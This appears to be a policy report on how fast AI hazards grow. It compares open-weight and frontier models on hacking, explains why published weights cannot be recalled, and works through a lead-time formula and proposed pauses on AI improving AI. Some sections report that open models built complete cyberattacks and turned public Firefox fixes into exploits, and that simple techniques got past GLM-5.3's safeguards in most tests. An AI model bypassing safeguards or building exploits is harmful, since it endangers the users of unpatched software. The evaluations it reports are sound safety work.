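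Followers have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-5 scores 150, well within the margin of error. Epoch's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. At that ratio, the formula would give a wait of more than two years. Distillation, published methods and bought training environments presumably explain much of the difference between the predicted and actual waits, and the index may also overstate Kimi K2.5's capabilities.

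Pilz and his co-authors expect the biggest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some warning and lets the leaders' models be used for defence. But an attacker only needs a model that can get past the existing defences, even if better models exist. For a capability like that, the access effect, in which more people can obtain a given capability over time, matters more than who leads.

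### How far behind open models are at hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is AISI's first public comparison of how well open and closed models hack. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model attempted 70 narrow tasks five times, with each task testing a particular skill. Of the tasks, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years of experience, and 8 suit experts with more than ten.

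GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack on a company that Mythos Preview had already completed and that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking even when it was new. Based on both kinds of test, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

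The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but those runs might all stall at the same early step.

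AISI treats the result from the networks as weaker evidence because it tested models on only a few networks. These had no active defenders, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The results cover only hacking, and AISI warned that they couldn't show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

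A few weeks later, in August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in cyber capabilities. Researchers at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

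### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed the leading models by about three months in general capability since 2023. In May 2026, it estimated that year's lag at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for hacking in October 2026. Differences in how the researchers measured the gap account for much of the contrast between these figures, in which it appears to widen, and AISI's, in which it appears to narrow.

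The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. In its May estimate, Epoch AI treated an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better, which gave a lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score gave six months with the same data. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, about seven months, since the best score rises by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI.

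The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. If a new open leader appears every four months and is three months behind at release, the lag will vary between three and seven months and average five. The same effect explains part of Barry's figure. GLM-5.3 ranks between GPT-5.4, from early March, and GPT-5.5, from late April. Z.ai planned to publish the weights at the end of August, when the lag would have been four to six months. By mid-October it had grown to six or seven.

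The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, and Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese companies do so slightly more than American ones, though he calls their models strong. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) adds that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set will misjudge the gap, just as a test that all the leading models have solved shows no gap.

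| Estimate | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
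| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Some estimates agree well when they cover the same subject and date. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. Overall, it found that GLM-5.2 matched only GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months in a study with 291 hacking tasks.

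These figures don't show the gap between open and closed models narrowing steadily. On Epoch's index, the gap closed completely for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then opened again when OpenAI released o1-mini. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. The narrowing AISI found is based on comparing two models from 2026 with a group from 2025. All these figures probably understate the gap to the best existing models, because companies don't release everything they have.

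The difference in ability that a given lag produces also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months, the leading models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as models four months behind can, and 2.8 times as long as models seven months behind can.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to what Moonshot calls the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, 3 trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. Smaller models reach similar performance later. Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis (copy kept by Longterm Wiki) found that a single card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI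 cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

X could restrict Grok's image editing within weeks of it being used to make large numbers of sexualised images, because Grok ran on the company's own computers. If people had been running copies at home, X could not have restricted those copies.

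The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them with a separate screening program, ban users, fix safeguards that people get around and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It can do these things only while it controls the computers that run the model. As AISI points out, a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. It can release a safer version later, but the old copies will keep working on private machines that nobody can monitor. Those copies matter less as better models appear and defences improve.

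A model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in its weights, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. Ordinary users sometimes do this by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless further training weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often missed the change. A licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence ruled out military use.

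GLM-5.3 came with more protection than most open models. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is necessarily part of a downloaded copy. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests and competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in the results, but AISI also found that safeguards were little obstacle when it tested earlier open models.

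### What open weights are good for

The developer's loss of control over an open model is an advantage for most users. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company. It can also adapt the model to its work, pay only for the computing, and keep using the same version, since no provider can change or discontinue it. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including part of AISI's.

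Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Which of them is closer to the truth depends largely on the defender, since a software company with its own security staff can use a new model within days.

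Z.ai also argues, on grounds of fairness, that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software should have tools like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of trusted organisations. Attackers also target these teams and volunteers, who can rarely afford to spend much on security.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. As costs fall, more people can build a given model, so permanent control would require ever closer surveillance of what people do with their computers.

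*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how societies can use the time before an AI capability spreads widely. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Societies can make harmful use less likely, defend against it, or limit and repair the damage. Against hacking, this could mean keeping some systems off the internet, fixing flaws faster and keeping backups out of intruders' reach.

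Mythos Preview was a fairly clear test of how AI capabilities spread. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but restricted access, letting selected defenders use it to search important software for flaws. The defenders found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues. Another company's model, GLM-5.3, followed within about five months.

Users remain exposed to a software flaw until a programmer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Once such a model is widely available, a slow update can put users at greater risk than before the fix, because attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

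People disagree about how much harm has followed. Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, since little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. So many serious flaws in widely used software then came to light that people spoke of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view that open release speeds up the risk without transforming it, but says he is nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps an attacker has to get right. Many of the disclosures may also have come from defenders. Neither the quiet month after GLM-5.3 nor Black October settles how large the hazard is.

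The buffer also begins only when the public learns of a new capability. If a company keeps one secret for three months, defenders outside it lose three months they could have used to prepare.

### Measures before release

Since a developer can't correct model weights after publishing them, it has to do most of its safety work before release. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and no copy contains it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models protected by other methods, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it in the prompt.

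According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot similarly removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than specialised biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and finding a flaw in order to repair it takes most of the skills an attacker needs.

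Z.ai chose differently with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. It then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners had access. The delay added little to a buffer of about five months, but it gave those partners some time with the model before anyone could download it.

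Both companies acted voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release because the models are hard to monitor afterwards. No common standard yet determines when a model is too dangerous to publish, so one developer can publish a model that another would withhold.

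### Chips as a stock

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that the spread of nuclear weapons was partly controllable because they require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck, but training and running large models requires advanced chips, which few companies can make. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

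Like the CFCs in old refrigerators, chips that are already installed stay in place when new sales are banned. Chinese companies have also avoided import restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule aimed at this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

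Chips are easier to control than CFC banks, because a data centre operator can end a customer's access to them in a day, while nobody can stop the gas leaking from the foam in millions of walls. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The models it has already published would be unaffected.

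New supply also matters more for chips than it did for CFCs in the last years of production. The installed computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If a country had kept pace and then lost all new supply, after 20 months it would have a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

Unlike a bank of CFCs, which empties as it leaks, a chip can train one model after another until it wears out or becomes too expensive to run. Better training methods also make the same chips more useful. If those methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, then in two years a fixed stock of chips will be able to train a model that would take nine times as many chips today.

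## How growth rate and delay determine the lead time that remains

For a hazard that grows steadily, the effective lead time depends on the doubling time, the response lag, and how far the dangerous level is above today's level.

### The formula

Let *H*₀ be the size of the hazard today and *T* its doubling time. After a time *t*, the hazard has grown to

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose it becomes dangerous at *K* times its present size. It gets there when 2^(t/T) equals *K*, so the time it needs is

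t = T × log₂K

The term log₂K is the number of doublings between the present level and the dangerous one. For *K* = 16 it is 4, because four doublings make 16. With a response lag *R*, the effective lead time *L* is

L = T × log₂K − R

The table works this out for a dangerous level of 16 times the present one and a lag of 16 months.

| Doubling time | Time until the hazard is 16 times as large | Effective lead time | Growth during the lag |
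|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 0 | 16 times |
| 7 months | 28 months | 12 months | 4.9 times |
| 25 years | 100 years | 98 years 8 months | 1.04 times |

If a hazard doubles every four months, a government has to decide today, but if it doubles every seven months, the government has a year to gather evidence and debate. If it doubled every 25 years, roughly the rate at which the world's nuclear arsenals grew after 1963, the government would have 77 years to decide, even with a lag of 23 years.

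The last column comes from a rule that applies to any steady growth: a lag multiplies the hazard by 2^(R/T).

If a society learns to tolerate twice as much of a hazard, log₂K rises by one and the society gains only one doubling time, which is 25 years for the slow hazard and four months for the fast one. To make up for a further 16 months of delay in the fast case, it would have to withstand 256 times the present level instead of 16 times.

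No lead time remains when the doubling time *T* equals *R*/log₂*K*. The European Union will take 80 months to get from its first proposal for the AI Act to the rules for high-risk uses. At *K* = 16, a lag that long would use up the whole lead time for anything that doubles every 20 months or faster.

The formula assumes that growth continues at its full rate until the end of the lag and then stops, but many measures slow growth gradually. If the growth rate falls evenly to zero over the 16 months, the fast hazard grows fourfold during the lag instead of 16-fold, and the government can wait eight months before it decides. The formula therefore underestimates the lead time for phased measures that start to work early.

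### The three cases side by side

| Case | What grows | Growth | Doubling time | Lag | Doublings per lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Amount in the air | 5% a year (assumed) | 14 years | about 15 years, 1985 to 2000 | 1.1 |
| Arsenals, world | Warheads | 2.9% a year | 25 years | 23 years, 1963 to 1986 | 0.9 |
| Arsenals, Soviet Union | Warheads | 10.3% a year | 7 years | 23 years | 3.3 |
| AI, delay of the EU's high-risk rules | Length of task | 3.3 to 10 times a year | 3.6 to 7 months | 16 months | 2.3 to 4.4 |
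| AI, EU proposal to original start date | Length of task | from 10 seconds to over 16 hours | about 5 months or less | 64 months | more than 12 |

The lags mean different things for each hazard. For CFCs, the 1.1 doublings are calculated as if the gas had kept accumulating at 5% a year until 2000. The real increase was smaller because the cuts began to work before then. The arsenal rows show actual growth, but implementing the test ban faster would not have shortened the 23 years. The AI lags are incomplete because capabilities are still growing, and the EU's rules for high-risk uses won't stop that growth.

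The effect of a doubling also differs from row to row. Doubling the amount of CFC-12 doubles the chlorine it releases, but twice as many warheads don't necessarily do twice the damage. For AI, Fithian found that even equal multiples of the time horizon can differ greatly in difficulty. The 12 doublings in the last row therefore don't mean that AI is thousands of times as dangerous as in 2021. But they do show that anyone who based a rule on 2021 capabilities was planning for very different models from those in use when the rule was due to start.

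### Checking the arithmetic on COVID-19

In early 2020, infections with the new coronavirus doubled within days. Several teams have modelled what might have happened if governments had acted earlier.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020) did this for the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*. They modelled transmission within and between counties, fitted the model to reported cases and deaths, and estimated how far transmission fell in each place from mid-March. They then reran the epidemic with the same changes one or two weeks earlier. The first version of the paper, from May 2020, gives these results for the period up to 3 May:

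| Measures start | Reported cases avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 62% | 55%, about 36,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 84% | 83%, about 54,000 |

If each week of delay multiplies an epidemic by the same factor, acting two weeks earlier should have the effect of acting one week earlier, applied twice. Acting one week earlier leaves 38% of the cases, so acting two weeks earlier should leave 38% of 38%, or about 15%. The model gives 16%. For deaths, one week leaves 45%, so two weeks should leave about 20%, and the model gives 17%. The results follow the rule fairly closely, with an implied doubling time of five to six days.

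The rule matches the model less closely when it uses growth figures from the time. Reported US deaths were doubling roughly every three days in late March. At that rate, a week's delay would mean a fivefold increase, and the share avoided by starting a week earlier would be 80%, well above the model's estimate. One likely reason for the gap is that New York, where the virus spread unusually fast, dominated the early national count. An earlier start also adds a week under the measures before 3 May, during which infections keep accumulating, though more slowly.

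The estimate makes the doubtful assumption that people would have stayed at home just as readily a week earlier, when far fewer Americans had died. It also stops on 3 May. Some people who had escaped infection by then caught the virus later, so part of the benefit was only a delay in infection.

Models of other countries give similar factors. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning and colleagues estimated that the virus in Germany at first spread at a rate of 0.41 a day while people recovered at a rate of 0.12. The difference of 0.29 gives a doubling time of 2.4 days, so five days should change the number of cases by a factor of 4.3. According to a review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, the German model showed at least a threefold difference when social distancing began five days earlier or later. The review also cites a model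 by Yang and colleagues in which the epidemic reached 40,991 cases when measures began five days earlier and 351,874 when they began five days later. Ten days of delay therefore multiplied cases by 8.6, equivalent to a doubling every 3.2 days.

Not all the evidence shows a large effect. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions that issued their orders at different times and found that timing changed the number of days to the peak by only about one day. The effect was stronger for regions that acted late, and the study suggests there may be a date after which an order achieves much less. But the formula describes the height of the peak, not the number of days to reach it. People in many places had also begun to stay at home before any order required it, which makes the comparison less clear.

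*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* shows that a measure a society can sustain only briefly should start close to the peak to keep total infections low. If it starts very early, nearly everybody remains susceptible and the epidemic resumes when it ends. The paper also considers holding a measure back while scientists learn more about the disease. A fast epidemic leaves effectively no time for that, so waiting becomes useful only once strong measures have suppressed transmission. A government that wants to learn before it commits may therefore have to slow the hazard first.

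### Preparing rules before anyone needs them

Each month cut from the response lag adds a month to the lead time. Officials can often save time most easily on drafting, consultation and setting up an authority, because they can do this work before they know whether the measure will be necessary. They can then write the rule so that it takes effect when the hazard reaches a certain level.

The threshold has to lie below the dangerous level, because the hazard keeps growing while the rule takes effect. To stop at *K*, the rule has to start at

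K / 2^(R/T)

With *K* = 16, a doubling time of four months and the full 16-month lag, the threshold is the present level, so the rule has to start now. If preparation has cut the remaining lag to four months, the rule can start a year from now, when the hazard is eight times its present size.

Such a rule can fail if officials misjudge the growth rate. Suppose they believe the hazard doubles every seven months and set the threshold at 10.8 times the present level, which would be right for a four-month lag. If the hazard actually doubles every four months, it will have reached 21.5 times the present level when the rule takes effect. A cautious threshold assumes fast growth, so the rule may start before it is necessary.

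Somebody also has to measure the hazard reliably. METR says that evaluating a model usually takes at least one to two weeks and that publication can come much later. Two weeks is only an eighth of the doubling time at the faster rate, which is tolerable. The bigger problem is reliability. METR's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AI capabilities also jump with each new model, so a model could pass both the threshold and the dangerous level by the time a developer finishes training it.

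The Montreal Protocol has an arrangement of this kind, which lets its members tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its list without each country having to ratify the change. They still have to meet and agree, but skipping ratification removes one of the slowest steps.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed thresholds for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the pacing principle would bar companies from training or deploying a model above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei's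 essay is an early outline and doesn't yet give numbers for the thresholds.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait is worth

Slower growth adds more lead time than a shorter lag does. The formula multiplies the doubling time *T* by log₂K, so at *K* = 16 each month added to *T* gives four more months of lead time.

Amodei's speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the work of building better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety and security work. The company has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November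 to January.

The table converts these periods into doublings of the time horizon, as if all progress stopped for the whole period.

| Period | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Six weeks | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Even the longest wait would prevent at most a roughly 1.8-fold increase in the time horizon, which is less than one doubling. At the slower growth rate, a 60-day wait would prevent an increase of only about a fifth.

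The true value of a single wait is lower, because people and older models would continue the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. If the wait removed that entire speed-up, 90 days of work would achieve what now takes 53, so the company would lose 37 days of progress, or about a third of a doubling at the fastest rate. The wait would remove only part of the speed-up, since the previous model would still be available.

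However, the wait would recur with every model. Suppose a developer needs six months between major models, capability doubles every four months, and the developer has to wait three months each time. If all work stopped during the wait, the doubling time would rise from four months to six, and the lead time in the earlier example would rise from zero to eight months. If work continued without help from AI, the doubling time would rise to about 4.8 months and the lead time to a little over three.

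The wait also becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. If AI made progress five times as fast, doing without it for 90 days would reduce progress by 72 days instead of 37. Amodei's stated purpose is to keep the process from "accelerating out of control", and a rule that has little effect now could still be worth having for that purpose.

Computing power would keep growing during a wait. The installed capacity of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, so it grows 23% in 90 days, and a developer could use the extra capacity to make up some of the lost time.

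One company's restraint has a much smaller effect than a common rule. Parekh notes that, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic waits and a competitor doesn't, the most capable model may arrive only slightly later, or no later at all. Waiting still puts the company at a real disadvantage, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Anthropic also says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a benefit that doesn't depend on what competitors do.

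A common rule needs a legislature, which adds its own delay. If Congress took about a year, as California did over SB 53, and the time horizon kept doubling every 4.3 months, the time horizon would grow sevenfold before the first compulsory wait began, far more growth than any single wait could prevent. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, the heads of several competing companies agreed within hours, but Parekh writes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and that Washington called the idea a hoax.

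Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In the formula, a complete stop adds exactly its own length to the lead time. Its value depends on how governments and companies use that time.

### Growth that speeds up or slows down

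AI progress has already departed from the assumption of a steady doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A planner who assumed 210 days would have expected a 16-fold increase to take 28 months, but at 135 days it takes 18.

When the doubling time changes, the formula uses the sum of the individual doubling times instead of four times a single value. The next table shows cases where each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

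| First doubling takes | Lead time if doublings get 10% shorter | If they stay the same | If they get 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 7 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |

A negative lead time means a decision made today comes too late. In the slower case, even a 10% acceleration removes a third of the time available.

Past data give little help in choosing between the columns, because the absence of slowing so far is weak evidence about when slowing will begin. METR found that an exponential curve fits the years from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels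 off.

The case for acceleration is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Lifland and colleagues had not expected a speed-up of 1.7 so soon. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave it a probability below 4%. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers is likely to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their conclusion relies heavily on one METR report, which gives a wide range for the speed-up. A value at the low end of that range, 1.3, would be much less surprising.

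There is also evidence against acceleration. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a widening gap between tasks that a program can check, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced for them. Naam's figures on slower growth in real work also support this view. If research taste is what limits progress, faster coding will speed it up by less than the benchmarks imply. Still, wrongly expecting steady growth is the worse error, because a government's measure then comes too late. A government that wrongly expects acceleration has some months to spare.

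### An unknown dangerous level

Nobody knows the value of *K* for AI. A model that can do month-long tasks might cause a catastrophe, or it might be manageable. *K* will also differ between hazards, and some may have no threshold. Chlorine, for example, destroys some ozone at any concentration.

Uncertainty about the dangerous level matters less when a hazard grows quickly. If that level could be anywhere from 16 to 64 times the present one, the uncertainty spans two doublings. For a hazard that doubles every 25 years, that is 50 years, and learning more could change the whole policy. For one that doubles every four months, it is only eight months, so a study that took a year to find the level would use up more time than its answer could add.

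The same holds for errors in measuring the present level. ErnestScribbler estimated that METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate. The middle range of Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours, a span of 1.4 doublings, or six months. Two people who disagree by a factor of two or three about what AI can do would therefore differ by at most about half a year on when a measure has to be ready.

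An error in the doubling time affects the lead time more because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings. At *K* = 16, raising the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.3 months adds almost three months of lead time, and raising it from 4.3 to 7 months adds nearly eleven.

### From capability to harm

A capable model does no damage until somebody uses it, and widespread use takes time. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than the speed of technical progress, limits how fast AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. The argument goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

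If they are right, the formula is missing a term. Let *D* be the time between the appearance of a capability and its harmful use on a large scale. Then

L = T × log₂K + D − R

If *D* is five years, even the hazard that doubles every four months leaves five years to act, and the pace of AI progress matters far less than the previous calculations suggest.

*D* varies widely between uses, though. A hospital, bank or army has to buy a system, test it, train people and change its procedures, whereas a criminal needs no procurement process. Grok users made millions of sexualised images within 11 days of getting an easy way to do it. For hacking, *D* may consist mainly of the adaptation buffer (the time until a strong model becomes widely available), which Barry estimates at six to seven months. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for harms from institutions adopting AI, such as unfair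 hiring decisions, and weakest for harms from individuals misusing it.

Slow institutions also lengthen the response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. When a legislature takes years to pass a law, the delay adds to *R*. Slow adoption adds to *D*, for example when a hospital takes years to start using a tool. Institutional slowness helps only where it adds more to *D* than to *R*.

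Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they don't conclude that society can wait. They accept that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time, but they argue that people who concentrate on slowing AI down neglect everything that happens between the model and the damage. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which in the formula would mean a higher *K* and a shorter *R*. Resilience alone would have to keep doubling to match a hazard that keeps doubling, so for fast hazards it works best together with a shorter lag or slower growth.

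### Faster defence

AI helps defenders as well as attackers, so the growth of an attacker's capability overstates the growth of the danger. What matters is the attacker's advantage, the ratio of one side's capability to the other's. If attack doubles every *Tₐ* and defence every *T_d*, the ratio doubles every

1 / (1/Tₐ − 1/T_d)

If attack capability doubles every four months and defence every six, the ratio of attack to defence doubles every 12 months. With that doubling time, the original formula gives a lead time of 32 months instead of zero. If both sides improve equally fast, the ratio never grows and the lead time is unlimited.

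Defenders are working faster. Parekh says Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the security issues in its systems. Lambert thinks efforts to fix the world's software sped up after the wave of serious flaws in October 2026, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before leveling off.

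AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes more than it speeds up other parts of defence, but the fixes still have to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that this last step can be too slow. In their Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned public fixes into working attacks in under two days, while both browser makers in the study send out updates weekly, which is fast for the industry. The experiments failed against the other browser, and the researchers make no claim about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

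How long users are exposed to a software flaw can depend more on how fast the fix reaches them than on how fast attackers work. Suppose a fix takes seven days to reach users and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw. Users are then exposed for five days. If better AI halves the attacker's time, the exposure rises to six days, and even an instant attack would raise it only to seven. If the software maker instead halves the delivery time to three and a half days, the exposure falls to one and a half.

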